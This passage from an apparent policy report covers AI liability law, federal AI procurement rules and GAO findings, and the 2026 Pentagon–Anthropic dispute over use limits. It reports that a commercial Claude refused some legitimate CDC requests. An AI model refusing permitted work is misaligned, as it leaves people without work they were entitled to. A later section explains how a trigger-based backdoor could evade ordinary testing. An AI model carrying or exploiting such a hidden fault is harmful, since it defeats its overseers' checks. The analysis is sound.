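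Contractors can also ask for written orders, their least expensive precaution. After *Hencely*, a company that wants to leave a model unattended at night has good reason to get an officer's signature first. That could improve safety, because officers may refuse to sign, and investigators can later identify those who did. But the signature also makes the decision the military's. If the model then fails, the contractor can invoke *Yearsley* and the government can invoke its immunity, leaving an injured soldier with nobody to sue.

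Congress could restore or reduce the contractors' protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists options including a law that overrides *Hencely* and one that protects only contractors following specific government commands. It also notes that the decision overturned similar rules in other federal appeals courts, so the change extends beyond the Fourth Circuit.

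### Draft laws on AI developers

Two proposals in Congress would make AI developers easier to sue, though neither has become law. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the act would make it easier for third parties to bring claims against developers. In December, three other representatives published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. The AI policy publication Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

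It is unclear whether liability under the SAFE AI Act would extend to models the government uses. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), described civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but did not mention liability or government customers. The answer would depend largely on whether the final law exempts military systems and whether it counts soldiers as third parties. The phrase "unintended actions" might cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network but not a model that gives a welfare officer a wrong answer.

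If the law covered government uses, it could weaken the defence in *Boyle*, which protects suppliers from state law. A company sued under a federal statute would need another defence, perhaps *Yearsley*. The sponsors also want states to remain free to adopt stronger protections, so the law would probably still allow state claims like Hencely's. But a law that makes developers liable might not cover a contractor that runs another company's model, and at Bagram the Army faulted the contractor for how it supervised its work.

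## Contract terms for AI bought by the US government

Agencies often buy AI from private companies, and the contract can require precautions before an agency starts using a system, whereas a lawsuit comes after someone has been hurt. Contract terms can therefore make a supplier careful even when nobody can sue. A supplier can also use a contract to limit how the government uses its product. In 2026, such limits led to a public dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

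### How a contract can require safety

Suppose an agency wants a model to sort disability claims by urgency. Before choosing a supplier, it could test each bidder's model on 2,000 old claims that its staff have sorted and no bidder has seen. The contract could then set a threshold, such as missing no more than 2% of urgent claims, and give the agency access to the model's logs so that staff can check the error rate every month. It could require the supplier to announce changes to the model in advance, report serious errors within days, and accept a lower fee for any month in which the model missed the threshold. The contract could also limit how the model is used, for example by forbidding anyone to reject a claim on its output alone.

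Payment terms work best against frequent errors that the agency can measure, and do much less to prevent rare disasters. In the earlier example, the $2 million test made an accident four percentage points less likely. A supplier that would lose a $10 million contract after an accident would skip the test, because that reduction in risk is worth only $400,000 to it. The agency also has to be willing to withhold the money, and that decision may fall to the manager who wanted the system.

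### What M-25-22 requires

OMB issued its rules on buying AI on the same day as its rules on using it. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, sets out the terms that agencies must or should include in AI contracts. These terms apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid from about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that.

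| Contract term | Status in M-25-22 |
|---|---|
| Tests before award | Required "to the greatest extent practicable" |
| Access for monitoring and testing | Required, though the memorandum does not specify logs |
| Safeguards for high-impact AI | Required |
| Performance thresholds for new versions | Encouraged |
| Payment linked to performance | Encouraged |
| Notice of new AI features | Agencies "should consider" it |
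| Incident reports | No specific term |
| Suppliers' limits on use | No specific term |

The testing rules are fairly strong. An agency that evaluates a system independently must use data it has defined itself. The supplier should not have access to that data, because the supplier could use it to train its model to pass. A contract must not prevent the agency from sharing test results internally. The agency can let the supplier run the tests instead, but must then ask for enough detail to verify or repeat them, if practicable.

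Most of the terms on changes to a model are optional. A contract can therefore comply with M-25-22 even if the agency learns about a new version only after the supplier releases it, and even if the agency has no contractual right to go back to the old one.

General purchasing clauses fill some of these gaps. The government's standard terms for commercial products have long let an agency reject work that does not meet the contract, or end the contract early. But they excuse the supplier from paying for the wider losses caused by defects in accepted work, unless the supplier gave an express warranty. Defence contracts have long required suppliers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but dangerously wrong answers from a model do not necessarily count as a cyber incident.

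M-25-22 does not cover intelligence agencies, AI that is part of a national security system, or common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text. A footnote describes high-impact AI in terms of output that is "the primary basis" for a decision, whereas the wording in OMB's rules on use is "a principal basis". Under the footnote, those rules take precedence, but a purchasing official who read only the footnote might classify too few systems as high-impact.

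### GAO's review of 13 purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases in depth: four at the Defense Department, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs, and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. GAO's auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible. They chose the purchases for variety, so the findings do not represent all federal AI. The agencies signed all 44 agreements before OMB issued M-25-22, so the review shows which problems the memorandum needed to solve, but not whether it has solved them.

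GAO compared agency-directed purchases with supplier-driven ones. An agency that starts from its own needs can write requirements for AI before it picks a supplier, but leaders at Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract can take two years to award. In a supplier-driven purchase, the company offers something the agency did not ask for, such as the chatbot GSA acquired as an extra in its building-maintenance software. The agency gets new features sooner, but the contract may contain no terms about AI. GAO warned that this raises the risk of unexpected costs and of model drift, a gradual loss of reliability. Some of these extras may also fall outside M-25-22 because they are part of common commercial products.

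The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had trouble with both testing terms and data rights. It wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters, and used an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines. That contract did not let FEMA require the supplier to test the tool after the award to improve it. FEMA also bought a model that assessed damage from storms and other disasters using aerial images, but did not secure the right to share the results with other federal and state agencies, which needed them for disaster recovery.

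The Defense Department also put speed ahead of care with Maven, its image-analysis system. It first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, and officials then found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They later gave several companies small contracts to test their products before committing to larger contracts, and began adding performance requirements.

Lessons like these seldom reached other buyers. None of the four agencies required officials to record them. FEMA's staff noticed that the damage model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to make mistakes in regions unlike those in its training data. They told the supplier but kept no record for colleagues, and FEMA continued with the supplier for another year. FEMA had retired both tools by February 2026. Veterans Affairs dropped a model for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts in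 survey answers because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. The department recorded no lessons, although it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons about buying AI and to submit them to a website run by GSA. Sharing them could help, because officials told GAO that they each had to work out how to buy AI on their own, and a buyer with no tested clauses to copy is more likely to accept the supplier's terms. But only executive branch agencies can use the website, so the public will not be able to see which suppliers' products caused problems.

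### Anthropic's two limits

The Defense Department began using Claude in 2024 and signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the department used its models.

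In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Hegseth made this a general policy in his January 2026 AI strategy, which called for models without supplier limits on lawful military use and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

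Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the reasons for the company's limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It also thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

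Michael set out the department's view in a memo on 2 March. He objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law" and argued that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. As evidence, he later said that in December Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Michael was also concerned that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic had done nothing to stop that use, and Amodei assured the department that the company did not object to it.

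### The government's measures

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He called its concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

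The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and the department then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Justice Department later took a narrower position in court, saying that defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

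Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of its agreement with the department.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that Hegseth had used two different laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts.

The California case concerned the orders from Trump and Hegseth and a 2010 law meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging or subverting sensitive military systems. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She reasoned that the 2010 law dealt with covert acts, not open arguments about contract terms. Michael had emailed Amodei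 the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The department had also broken its own regulations, which require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risks. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. NASA and the Nimrod team had similarly let people with a stake in a decision assess its risks.

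The case in Washington, D.C., concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. On 25 September, the federal appeals court there ruled two to one for the department. In Judge Gregory Katsas's view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

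The rulings are compatible in practice. The department may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but Lin's ruling rejected the broader ban on other business with Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month.

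Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for that prediction.

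### What other suppliers accepted

In July 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had not raised Anthropic's concerns suggests they were willing to accept broader terms. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told staff that a "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal was "safety theater", but he was describing a competitor's contract.

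Outsiders have difficulty comparing these deals. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Biddle (2026) explained in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Even when a contract permits any lawful use, the supplier may have trained the model to refuse some requests.

### Who decides what a model is fit for

The department's argument is more persuasive on surveillance. If the law gives Americans too little protection, Congress can change it, whereas voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. Private limits can also be impractical. A commander who uses several models would have to know each supplier's terms, and could not wait for a company to reply. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the department, Thayer (2026) criticised the "operational uncertainty"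 that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A supplier's restrictions can also obstruct harmless work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

Anthropic's argument is more persuasive on autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails. Morton Thiokol's engineers drew on such knowledge when they recommended that NASA not launch Challenger in the cold. A use can be lawful even if nobody has tested the model for it, since the law on operational testing applies only to major weapons programmes. However, Anthropic also described its limits as essential to its founding purpose, so it might have kept them even if Claude had passed a demanding test.

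The department's officials can waive most of its Responsible AI policy, but they cannot waive limits that suppliers are able to insist on in a contract. These limits are weak if the supplier cannot see how customers use the model, because it would then learn of a violation only if someone inside the department reported it. They also do not prevent careless uses that the contract allows.

If the department can insist on being allowed any lawful use of the AI it buys, how carefully it uses that AI depends on the law and on its own policies, including the directive on autonomous weapons that it is revising. That makes officials who answer to Congress responsible, but they are under pressure to move quickly and may personally lose little if there is an accident.

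The department's response could do more harm than the loss of the two limits. A supplier that has seen a competitor threatened with billions of dollars in losses may decide not to mention a weakness in its model. The supplier could lose a defence in a later lawsuit by staying silent, but the government's displeasure is the more immediate danger. Lin wrote that a technology supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions". The appeals court's decision leaves suppliers less sure of that. The CCIA, a technology trade group, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what can count as a supply chain risk and made contractors' position more uncertain.

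The government could have avoided much of this damage by refusing to buy. Anthropic's lawyer made that point to the appeals court in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Another option is a contract that bars each use until the model passes a test specified for that use. The supplier could propose the test and disclose known weaknesses, while the department would run the test and make the final decision. This would suit autonomous weapons better than surveillance, because no test can settle how closely a government should watch its citizens.

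### How far a buyer can check a model

The department first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, but later dropped that claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it, and an installed model does not change by itself. A new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers.

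The department's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly build a fault into a new version. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find such a fault. If a supplier trained a model to fail only when a message contained one particular sequence of eight letters, a million tests with different random sequences would have roughly a one in 200,000 chance of finding the fault, because there are about 209 billion possible sequences. But any supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. A replacement model from a company that has accepted all the department's terms would be no easier to inspect.

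Tests are much better at finding ordinary unreliability, which was Anthropic's concern about autonomous weapons. Testers can measure how often a model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one if they use realistic conditions and enough examples. This may take longer than the department's 30-day target for new models allows.

A buyer can also compare a model's answers with those of a competitor's model. Disagreements would show staff which answers to check, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. If a new version is worse, the agency needs a right to return to the old one. M-25-22 only encourages this right for civilian agencies and does not address it for national security systems.
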